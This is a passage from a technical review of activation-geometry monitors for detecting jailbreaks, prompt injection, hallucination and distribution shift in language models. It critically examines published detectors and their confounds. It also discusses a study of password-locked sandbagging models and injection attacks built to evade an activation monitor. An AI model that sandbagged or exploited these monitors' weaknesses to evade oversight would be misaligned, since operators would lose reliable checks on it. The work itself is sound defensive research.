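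The likely reason is that shuffling removes different structure from the two clouds. Tokens within a coherent prompt share a topic and a context, which keeps the dimension at around 10. Shuffling weakens this shared structure, so the tokens spread in more directions and the dimension rises. In a pool, each point is the last token of a different text. The last token of a coherent passage can carry a summary of that passage, so the points differ in many ways, and typical estimates are around 40. A shuffled passage gives the model less to summarise, so the last tokens differ in fewer ways and the dimension falls.

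Viswanathan and colleagues explain the pool's high dimension less convincingly. They attribute it to the weak similarity in meaning between prompts, but they also say that shuffling lowers the dimension because shuffled last tokens have less meaning in common. If the first explanation is right, having less meaning in common should raise the dimension.

Pooled estimates also depend heavily on which words the prompts end with. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When they used 25 words of each type, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

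They traced this to which neighbours the formula uses. Hidden states of the same word tend to cluster. If each word occurs more often than the number of neighbours examined, all of a point's neighbours can be occurrences of the same word, and the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. If each word occurs only a few times, the neighbours must include other words, and the estimate describes how words differ from one another. Osman and colleagues predicted from the word counts alone where the switch would occur, and the prediction held in all eight models they tested.

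The same counting applies to a single prompt, although they did not test that case. When GRIDE uses the second and fourth nearest neighbours, a word that occurs five times can have its own repetitions as all four of its nearest neighbours. A prompt that keeps repeating its rules may therefore have an unusual estimated dimension for reasons unrelated to its intent.

### Whether the estimate is a dimension at all

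*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that these estimators do not track the true dimension of hidden states. A Lipschitz map, which can stretch distances only by a limited factor, cannot raise the dimension of a set of points. The paper shows that the layers of most neural networks are Lipschitz maps, so the true dimension should never increase from one layer to the next. Yet nearly every study finds that the estimates increase over the early layers.

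Their theorem applies less neatly to language models than to image classifiers. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so a token's state at one layer is not a function of its own state at the previous layer alone, and its variation can grow. Their second argument avoids this problem. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many prompts of a given length and finitely many possible hidden states, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

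Schulte and Rügamer found that intrinsic dimension estimates rise and fall across layers much like an entropy measure of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. They used last tokens pooled across prompts, so the resemblance may not hold within single prompts. The estimates could be useful to a monitor even if they don't measure dimension. But if a simpler measure of spread carried the same information, operators would have no reason to run a neighbour search, which takes computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

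### The malicious-prompt test

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether intrinsic dimension can identify attacks. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, computed GRIDE at every layer, and gave the resulting 32 numbers to a logistic regression, a classifier that learns one weight per layer. The prompts came from three public collections, which they call MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK. The source of ATTACK contained only jailbreaks, so they added harmless texts from the Pile. They kept prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens and used 3,000 attacks and 3,000 harmless prompts. They trained on 80% of these, tested on the rest, and repeated this over five random splits.

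They compared the results with those of Llama Guard 3 from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google, two language models trained to recognise unsafe text. They also trained a logistic regression on the entropy of the tuned lens's predictions at each layer. Since the classes are balanced, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Accuracy of each detector | MALICIOUS | JAILBREAK | ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
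| GRIDE profile | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Tuned-lens entropy | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

On ATTACK, the classifier reached about 85% using only the first half of the network's layers, so a monitor could stop a request before the model finished processing it.

The GRIDE classifier's large lead over Llama Guard and ShieldGemma is weak evidence that dimension itself is a useful signal. Those models applied general safety policies to collections they had not been fitted to, while the GRIDE classifier learned from up to 4,800 labelled examples of the same collection it was tested on. The entropy classifier had the same advantage, and it did better than GRIDE on two of the three collections. The comparison also lacks a linear probe trained on the hidden states with the same labels, so we can't tell how much information is lost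 by reducing each layer to a single number.

The test also doesn't show whether intrinsic dimension would work without labels, because Viswanathan and colleagues report no results for a threshold set on harmless prompts alone.

### Shorter prompts

Most chat requests are shorter than 500 tokens, so Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the test for shorter ranges. Each cell lists the GRIDE classifier's accuracy first and the entropy classifier's second.

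| Tokens | MALICIOUS | JAILBREAK | ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.96 |
| 200–300 | 0.85 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| 300–400 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.59 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| 400–500 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.97 |
| 500–600 | 0.97 / 0.92 | – | 0.97 / 0.88 |

Below 500 tokens, entropy scores highest in every cell. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute GRIDE's weaker results on short prompts to the estimator's statistical properties. This explanation is consistent with the results on MALICIOUS, where accuracy rises steadily with prompt length.

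This explanation does not fit JAILBREAK, where GRIDE scores 0.59 to 0.68 on prompts under 500 tokens and 0.92 on prompts of 500 to 1,000. Going from 450 tokens to 750 reduces the expected random error only from 4.7% to 3.7%, far too little to explain that increase. The entropy classifier's score instead falls, from 0.98 at 400 to 500 tokens to 0.65 on the longer prompts. It seems more likely that the long prompts in this collection are a different kind of text. If many of them are variants of a few jailbreak scripts, for instance, the GRIDE classifier could have learned to recognise the scripts.

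The accuracy on ATTACK is suspicious for the opposite reason. It stays at 0.88 to 0.89 between 100 and 500 tokens, although the random error should fall by about half over that range. Noise apparently isn't what limits accuracy here, which suggests that the two classes lie far apart.

### Genre as an alternative explanation

A difference in genre could explain such a gap. The harmless half of ATTACK comes from the Pile, which includes scientific papers among other things, whereas the attacks are instructions to a chatbot. Pedashenko and colleagues found that dimension differs considerably between genres of ordinary text. Scientific and technical texts averaged 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and opinion, informal writing and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order was nearly the same in all three models.

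Intrinsic dimensions of 8 and 10.5 differ by about 30%, while the expected random error for a prompt of 100 to 200 tokens is 7 to 10%. A classifier could therefore separate scientific papers from fiction even in short texts. Many jailbreaks are role-play scripts, which resemble fiction more than papers, so the classifier may have learned to detect genre rather than jailbreaks. Harmless role-play requests of similar length would be a better normal class, because the classifier could not easily use genre or length to tell them from jailbreaks.

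Transfer between collections is the best evidence against this explanation. Viswanathan and colleagues trained classifiers on the first 15 layers with one collection and tested them on the others. They report that the GRIDE classifiers transferred well, especially those trained on MALICIOUS or ATTACK. Only ATTACK uses the Pile, so a classifier that works on the other collections must have learned more than how to recognise Pile text. It could still have learned a stylistic difference common to all three collections, and the evidence would be weaker if the collections share jailbreak scripts.

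### Later work

The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and as of December that year no one seems to have independently replicated the malicious-prompt test. Other recent work uses dimension for different purposes. For example, *Less is More* (Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues, 2025) measures the dimension of language models' hidden states to study the effects of training and fine-tuning.

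*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar detector. The paper found that dimensions estimated from single tokens were not enough to detect adversarial prompts, because a token's neighbours are often low-meaning stop words such as "the" and "of". The detector therefore turns each prompt into a single vector and estimates the dimension around that vector from its distances to neighbouring prompts. This also avoids the token limit, because the number of neighbours no longer depends on the prompt's length. Together with a measure of how sharply the text changes direction from word to word, this estimate detected about 99% of adversarial prompts.

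But CurvaLID takes its vectors from a separate small network rather than from the activations of the model it protects. Yung and colleagues trained this network to tell several collections of harmless prompts apart, and they used labelled attacks to train the final classifier.

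## Anisotropy, effective rank and the shape of the activation cloud

Intrinsic dimension estimates use the distances between neighbouring hidden states. A simpler approach measures how much a cloud of hidden states varies along straight directions, and whether a few directions account for most of the variation. In language models, a few directions usually dominate, a property called anisotropy. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, describe representations concentrated in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated content produces vectors pointing in similar directions. Researchers have attributed anisotropy to the training objective, the uneven frequency of words and the attention mechanism.

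Ordinary text already produces anisotropy, so a monitor has to detect a change in its amount rather than treat its presence as a warning. Anisotropy can be measured in several ways, and Bernas and colleagues caution that some published conclusions rely on brittle metrics.

### The covariance spectrum

Suppose a cloud contains $N$ hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_N$ with average $\bar h$. Its covariance matrix is

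$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the cloud along one of them. The covariance spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Rotating the cloud does not change the eigenvalues, so they do not depend on the choice of axes.

Let $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be the share of the total variance that lies along direction $i$. Three common statistics are

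$$\text{top-direction share} = p_1, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The top-direction share is one measure of anisotropy. The participation ratio and the effective rank both estimate how many directions the activation cloud varies along. Each equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and $k$ if it is spread equally over $k$ directions. For eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, the top-direction share is 0.8, the participation ratio is about 1.52, and the effective rank is about 1.89.

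| | Eigenvalues 8, 1, 1 | Three equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Top-direction share | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Participation ratio | 1.52 | 3 |
| Effective rank | 1.89 | 3 |

The participation ratio is lower than the effective rank in the uneven case because squaring the eigenvalues makes the small ones count for less.

"Effective rank" also means different things in different papers. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, apply the same formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This would give 2.63 for the uneven cloud instead of 1.89. They then divide by the largest possible rank, so their values run from 0 to 1. A monitor that used one paper's threshold with another paper's code could easily raise meaningless alarms.

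### Average cosine similarity and centring

Another measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of hidden states. It is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are random. Computing it does not require comparing every pair. If $\bar u$ is the average of the hidden states after rescaling each to length 1, then

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{N\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{N - 1}.$$

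This statistic therefore needs only one pass through the tokens and takes about as much compute as the norm. The formula also shows that it measures how strongly the vectors share a common direction. The covariance spectrum largely leaves that out, because it is computed after subtracting the average vector.

For example, the four hidden states (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) all point almost the same way, with an average cosine of 0.99. Subtracting their average, (10, 0, 0), leaves equal variation in two directions, so the top-direction share is 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. Without this step, called centring, the top direction is that of the average, its share rises to 0.99, and the effective rank falls to 1.06.

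### Outliers and prompt length

Kulkarni and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate calculations of anisotropy. Suppose a cloud has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. Its participation ratio and effective rank are both 4,096. If the variance of one coordinate rises to 4,096 and the others stay the same, the top-direction share becomes 0.5, the effective rank drops to 128 and the participation ratio drops to 4.

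Centring removes an outlier coordinate only if its value is the same for every token. Rescaling all coordinates to equal variance would help, but it would make the result depend on the choice of axes.

A single token can have the same effect. If a massive activation gives the first token of a 100-token prompt a norm of 1,000 and the other tokens have norm 1, the top-direction share is about 0.9999 even after centring. The spectrum then contains almost no information about the rest of the prompt.

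Prompt length also limits effective rank. After centring, the activations of $N$ tokens can vary in at most $N - 1$ directions, so a 25-token request can't have an effective rank above 24. An alarm triggered by low effective rank would therefore tend to flag short requests.

### When the measures disagree

The order in which two clouds rank can depend on the statistic. In cloud A, one direction holds half of the variance and 50 others hold 1% each. In cloud B, five directions hold 20% each.

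| | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-direction share | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 5 |
| Effective rank | 14.1 | 5 |

B has a higher participation ratio than A, but A's effective rank is nearly three times B's, because effective rank gives more weight to A's 50 small directions.

This happens with real text too. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors on 12 topics, with 50 answers per model and topic, and turned each answer into a vector with a separate embedding model. Within each model, answers about time were the least diverse of the 12 topics by average cosine (0.854), but the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, which made the cloud tight, but the small remaining differences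 pointed in many directions. These vectors represent whole answers, not hidden states, but the measures are calculated the same way for both.

A monitor's designer has to predict how an attack will change the activation cloud. For example, an attack that pulls all tokens towards one topic might raise the average cosine similarity without lowering the effective rank.

### How EigenTrack works

EigenTrack tracks many spectral statistics over a sliding window of the model's answer, using hidden states from several layers. The thesis *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) describes the method in more detail and recommends reading one layer in every three or four. For a 32-layer model with 4,096 coordinates per layer, eight layers give 32,768 numbers per token, which form one row of the window's matrix $H$. The main experiments use a window of $N = 30$ tokens, according to *Structure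 and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026), a summary of the thesis.

A full covariance matrix would have 32,768 rows and columns. EigenTrack instead computes a truncated singular value decomposition of $H$, which finds only the leading singular values $\sigma_i$, and obtains the eigenvalues as $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/N$. Twenty-two formulas then summarise the spectrum. They include:

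- the sum of the five largest eigenvalues;
- the spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of the effective rank;
- gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, expressed as ratios such as $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$;
- two measures of how far the spectrum lies from that of pure noise.

The noise comparison relies on the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory. If every coordinate is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the true variance is the same in every direction, but the covariance eigenvalues of a finite sample still differ by chance. For large samples, the law predicts that the non-zero eigenvalues lie between $\sigma^2(1-\sqrt q)^2$ and $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt q)^2$, where $q$ is the number of coordinates divided by the number of tokens. With $q = 1/4$, they range from $0.25\sigma^2$ to $2.25\sigma^2$. An eigenvalue well above this range suggests real structure.

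Ettori and colleagues expect normal answers to have a few such large eigenvalues. They predict that the spectrum will drift towards the noise pattern when the model invents facts or processes unfamiliar text.

The comparison may add little with a window this short. For 30 tokens and 32,768 coordinates, $q$ is about 1,092, and the law predicts eigenvalues between $1{,}027\sigma^2$ and $1{,}159\sigma^2$. The noise spectrum is almost flat, so distance from it mostly measures how uneven the observed spectrum is, which spectral entropy already measures.

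EigenTrack also does not centre its window, so a direction that all 30 tokens share can dominate the spectrum, as in the four-point example. Ettori and colleagues argue that the model's own normalisation keeps activations close to zero on average. But LayerNorm, which they cite, subtracts the average over each vector's coordinates, not over tokens, and Llama models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract an average.

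The earlier stages are fixed calculations. The last stage is a recurrent neural network, which processes the 22 numbers window by window and keeps a small memory of earlier windows. It has only a few thousand weights, but it learns them from labelled examples of normal and abnormal answers.

The labels may be essential, because the theory does not predict every statistic correctly. Ettori interprets a large sum of leading eigenvalues as a sign of structure, so factual answers should have larger sums, but hallucinated answers did instead. Hallucinated answers also had higher spectral entropy, meaning a more even spectrum. Both statistics can be higher if the total variance rises, for example when eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 become 10, 6 and 6. An operator who followed the theory would have set the alarm to go off at low eigenvalue sums, when it should go off at high ones.

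### EigenTrack on hallucinations

Ettori and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters from the LLaMa, Qwen, Mistral and LLaVa families (LLaVa also takes images as input). For the hallucination test, they gave each model passages from the HaluEval benchmark, each with either its original question or an unrelated one written by another model. A larger model checked the answers. The best version of the recurrent network reached AUROCs from 0.824 on Qwen 1.8B to 0.941 on LLaVa 7B.

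Unrelated questions are a convenient way to provoke hallucinations, but they mean that the groups also differ in whether the question fits the passage. The detector could learn to recognise mismatched questions, whether or not the answer is false. Including mismatched questions where the model correctly replied that the passage gives no answer would help separate the effect of the mismatch from that of hallucination.

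Ettori found that AUROC began near chance, rose fastest between the 8th and 16th generated tokens, and levelled off after about 32 tokens. With windows of 25 to 50 tokens, the detector added less than 10 milliseconds, excluding the language model's own running time.

Shorter windows were slower because each answer contained more of them. According to the method's description, the window moves forward one token at a time, but shorter windows would not then be slower for this reason, so the timed version presumably moved in larger steps. A monitor that updated at every token would take more time.

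### EigenTrack on distribution shift

To test the detection of distribution shift, Ettori and colleagues compared everyday questions from the WebQuestions dataset with questions about European law from EurLex. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.855 on LLaMa 1B to 0.958 on LLaVa 7B. The LLaVa figure is hard to interpret. According to Ettori, the normal prompts for that model asked for a description of a photograph while the shifted ones asked a legal question, so the detector could have succeeded by telling the two tasks apart.

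They also tested simpler scores on the LLaMa models. Cosine distance compares the directions of activations but not their lengths. The energy score combines the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens. Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely token. ODIN, an older method, adjusts the output probabilities to make differences in confidence clearer.

| AUROC | Trained on labelled legal questions | LLaMa 1B | LLaMa 3B | LLaMa 7B |
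|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | Yes | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Cosine distance | No | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| Energy score | No | 0.832 | 0.852 | 0.890 |
| ODIN | No | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.720 |

EigenTrack's lead over cosine distance shrinks from 0.036 on the smallest model to 0.004 on the largest. EigenTrack was also trained on labelled examples of the same shift it was tested on. An operator who did not know in advance that the unfamiliar text would be about European law could not train it that way, but could still use cosine distance.

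Results for smaller sets of statistics support the same conclusion. Ettori and colleagues retrained the recurrent network on every set of three statistics. On LLaMa 7B, the best set reached 0.807 in the distribution-shift test and the worst 0.724. A network trained with labels on three spectral statistics therefore did much worse than cosine distance, which uses no labels. Ettori and colleagues report no results for a simple threshold on effective rank or spectral entropy.

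The cosine distance result also calls for some caution, because the short, casual questions in WebQuestions differ from the legal language in EurLex in vocabulary and style as well as subject. A harder test would use everyday questions about law as the normal class and technical legal questions as the shifted class.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix, the fixed weights that turn the final hidden state into next-token scores. The rank did not consistently track how well the models predicted unfamiliar text, such as computer code. Performance on familiar text was a better guide. The rank also depended strongly on training settings such as batch size. Because the matrix is the same for every prompt, this result is relevant to choosing a model but doesn't show whether the effective rank of activations would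 flag an unusual input.

### Persistent homology

A spectrum describes only how far a cloud extends in each direction, so a ring and a filled disc can have the same eigenvalues. Persistent homology can tell them apart because it records how points join into clusters and loops.

The method connects every pair of points closer than some distance, and slowly increases that distance. At first each point is its own cluster. As connections form, clusters merge until all the points belong to one. Chains of connections may also close into loops, which disappear as connections across them fill them in with triangles. The method draws a bar for each cluster and each loop, from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it disappears. The collection of bars is called a barcode.

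The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are a simple example. At distance 1, adjacent corners connect, so the four clusters merge into one and a loop appears. At distance 1.41, opposite corners connect and the loop disappears. The barcode therefore has one loop bar of length 0.41.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this to prompt injection. They used the TaskTracker dataset, which has more than 62,000 examples, each combining a user's request with a retrieved document. In the poisoned examples, the document contains a planted instruction. Each point in their clouds is the last-token hidden state of a different prompt, so each cloud combines many requests.

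For each layer examined, the researchers drew 64 samples of clean prompts and 64 of poisoned prompts, with 4,096 prompts in each sample. They reduced each sample's barcode to 41 numbers, dropped those that largely duplicated others, and trained a logistic regression to separate clean samples from poisoned ones. The regression made no errors on the test samples in any of the six models, which ranged from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

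Clusters in poisoned samples tended to merge at larger distances, and loops tended to be fewer but last longer. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression. But in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others, and in the smallest model the change reversed at the last layer.

The most influential of the 41 numbers was the average distance at which clusters merge. This equals the average link length in the shortest network connecting all the points, so it mainly measures spacing. It doubles if all the hidden states double in length, so part of the result may reflect larger or more scattered activations, which simpler statistics could detect. The number of loops does not depend on scale, so scale can't explain the part of the result that comes from loops.

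### A pool of 4,096 prompts and a single request

The perfect scores are little evidence of how well a monitor could judge one request, because pooling makes very weak differences easy to detect. Suppose some statistic is on average only 0.1 standard deviations higher for poisoned prompts than for clean ones. For single prompts, this gives an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. Averages over 4,096 prompts have a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations and the AUROC is practically 1.

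The test samples were also not independent of the training samples, because many prompts must have appeared in both. Drawing 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts takes 262,144 draws, over four times the size of the whole dataset.

Fay and colleagues also got perfect separation with smaller pools in later layers of Mistral 7B, using 30 samples of 100 prompts per class. But a single request supplies only one point. An operator could compute barcodes for batches of traffic, though real attacks would be a small fraction of each batch. In the main test, every batch was either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Computing each 4,096-point barcode also took about 37 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

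Linear classifiers solved the single-prompt version of the task. On Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis trained on labelled activations classified 99.5% of held-out prompts correctly at layer 1 and all of them at the other four layers tested. Fay and colleagues say they mainly wanted to explain how the activations differ, rather than to build a better detector.

Two of their other analyses come closer to a runtime statistic. One plots each coordinate of a single prompt's activation as a point, with its value at one layer on the horizontal axis and its value at the next layer on the vertical axis. This gives thousands of points per prompt, enough to compute a barcode. In Mistral, the total length of the loop bars was higher for clean prompts in early layers and higher for poisoned prompts in later ones. In the smallest Phi-3 model, it was higher for clean prompts throughout. They report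 these results as averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind and give no detection rates for single prompts.

The other analysis uses a spectral statistic. For each prompt, they found the 30 most similar prompts in the data and divided the variance outside the top direction by the variance along it. For eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, this ratio is 2/8 = 0.25. In the middle layers, the ratio tended to be higher than normal when the model obeyed or ignored the planted instruction, and lower when it refused. An alarm triggered only by high values would miss refused attacks. An operator who cares only about successful attacks may accept that, but the alarm would also flag instructions the model had ignored. They chose 30 prompts because that gave the largest difference between the group averages, so the difference may be smaller on new data.

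### Sandbagging and adaptive attacks

Fay and colleagues also studied sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained a password and incorrectly otherwise. Logistic regression on the barcodes again separated the two conditions perfectly.

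The direction of the change was less consistent than for prompt injection. At all five layers examined in Llama 3 8B, loops formed at larger distances without the password. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern at the first two layers examined and the reverse at the last three. The password is a confounder, since adding a word to a prompt can change the activations of a model that never learned to sandbag. A comparison with the original models, given the same password, would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

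In a smaller test, they used injection attacks from a public competition, including some designed to evade an earlier activation monitor. The attack sample had 4 loops and the clean sample 12, which they take as evidence that the pattern survives such attacks. But the barcodes began with 50 clusters for the attacks and 64 for the clean prompts. Every distinct point starts as its own cluster, so the attack sample was smaller, and smaller samples tend to have fewer loops. The average merging distance, the most influential number in the main experiment, fell instead of rising, although the median rose.

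### Information that the spectrum misses

An accurate description of a cloud's shape can still miss a change in what the activations encode. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to tell two English translations of the Bible apart. In one condition, the training texts from each translation covered entirely different passages, so the model could succeed by recognising the passage. In another, both translations covered the same passages, so only style helped.

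The next test was whether each model's internal vectors still identified the passage. A trained linear map had to match a passage in one translation to the same passage in another. It succeeded more than 70% of the time for the model trained on different passages and less than 10% of the time for the model trained on shared ones.

The spectrum changed far less. Out of a possible 256, the effective rank went from 1.24 to 1.49 and the participation ratio from 1.06 to 1.13. In every condition, one direction held over 94% of the variance. The information about passages must have been mostly in the other directions, which together held less than 6%. A linear map can amplify those directions, but they barely affect a statistic weighted by variance. The effective rank rose as the information disappeared, although one might expect a model that encodes less to use fewer directions.

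The experiment is an extreme case. A classifier with two possible answers can be expected to put most of its variance into one direction, so its effective rank can't change much, while a chat model's activations are more varied. The small rise was also steady across the six conditions, so a sufficiently precise monitor might have detected it. But an operator could not have inferred from the size or direction of the rise that the model had stopped encoding which passage it was reading.

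## Predictive entropy inside the model

A monitor can also turn a hidden state into a next-token prediction and measure how uncertain that prediction is. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, the predictive entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability. For Llama 3's 128,000 tokens it can't exceed about 11.8, using natural logarithms. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of candidate tokens. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for example, give an entropy of 1.04 and about 2.8 candidates.

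Spectral entropy, the logarithm of the effective rank, uses the same formula as predictive entropy on different inputs. It measures how evenly the variance of many hidden states spreads over directions, while predictive entropy is computed from one hidden state and measures how evenly probability spreads over tokens. A model that confidently predicts a different token at every position can have high spectral entropy and low predictive entropy. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether predictive entropy rises with intrinsic dimension.

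### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Entropy at the last layer is calculated from the model's ordinary output distribution. Calculating it at earlier layers requires a lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into a next-token distribution. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) computes entropy this way in off-the-shelf models, without gradients or fine-tuning.

The simplest rule is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It ignores everything that the layers after $\ell$ would add to the hidden state and applies the model's last two steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

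$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. This method assumes that intermediate layers encode predictions in the same way as the last layer, which is often false. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Low entropy there would mean that the hidden state still resembles the current token, not that the model is sure of the next one. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the predictions of a small Pythia model differed from those of one 75 times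 larger by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts the numbers in each layer's map to bring the lens's distribution close to the model's final one, using ordinary text without labels. For Llama 3 8B, each map has about 16.8 million numbers, or 537 million for all 32 layers. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) restricts the matrix to a simpler form, which would reduce this to about 528,000 numbers per layer. In GPT-2 Small, the restricted lens agreed with an unrestricted one on the most likely token 88.8% of the time at the last layer but only 56.7% at the first, so early-layer readings depend heavily on the choice of lens.

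Nikolenko and colleagues use the logit lens, but their formula leaves out the final normalisation. If their code does too, the entropy depends partly on the activation norm. Doubling a hidden state would then double every token's score without changing the vector's direction. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, doubling would lower the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44.

### Levels and trends in an entropy trace

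Applying a lens at every token of a prompt gives an entropy trace, with one number per position. Level features describe how high the values are and how much they vary, regardless of their order. For the four-token trace 3.0, 2.6, 2.8, 2.1, the mean is 2.625, the maximum is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

Trend features depend on the order of the entropy values. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. In this trace, entropy rises in one of the six pairs (from 2.6 to 2.8) and falls in the other five, so tau is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. Spearman's rho is the correlation between each value's rank and its position. Monotonicity is the fraction of steps between neighbouring tokens in which entropy moves in a chosen direction.

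| | 3.0, 2.6, 2.8, 2.1 | 2.1, 2.8, 2.6, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.625 | 2.625 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| Spearman's rho | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| Monotonicity (downward steps) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Reversing the trace changes every trend feature but no level feature. Trend features can give conflicting results. In the trace 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, four of the five steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.8. But tau is +0.2, because every value in the second half is higher than every value in the first.

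### Three models and six dataset pairs

Nikolenko and colleagues tested these features on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, at eight evenly spaced layers in each. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The benign prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. This gave six pairs of datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. The main results come from a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

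| Mean AUROC over six pairs | Llama, layer 22 | Qwen, layer 25 | Gemma, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.801 | 0.762 | 0.800 |

These scores use the harmful direction estimated for each model on held-out data, which was downward for Llama and Qwen and upward for Gemma. The paper warns that further fine-tuning may shift this direction, in which case an operator would have to estimate it again.

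The harmful collections consist largely of plain harmful requests, without the role-play scripts or odd strings that make a prompt a jailbreak. The listed versions of Llama and Gemma are base models, which have not had the safety training that a jailbreak is meant to defeat. The experiment also includes no check on whether the models complied. For these reasons, it mainly measures how well entropy separates three collections of harmful requests from two collections of other text.

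Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that trends are more reliable than levels. On UltraChat and AdvBench, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.889 on Qwen, 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma, while tau stayed between 0.793 and 0.826. But this comparison uses one layer per model. Their results for Llama at all eight layers, averaged over the six pairs, look different:

| Llama layer | Monotonicity | Kendall's tau | Mean entropy |
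|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 0.604 | 0.687 |
| 8 | 0.936 | 0.622 | 0.768 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 0.600 | 0.725 |
| 17 | 0.936 | 0.651 | 0.604 |
| 22 | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| 26 | 0.947 | 0.842 | 0.738 |
| 31 | 0.865 | 0.724 | 0.912 |

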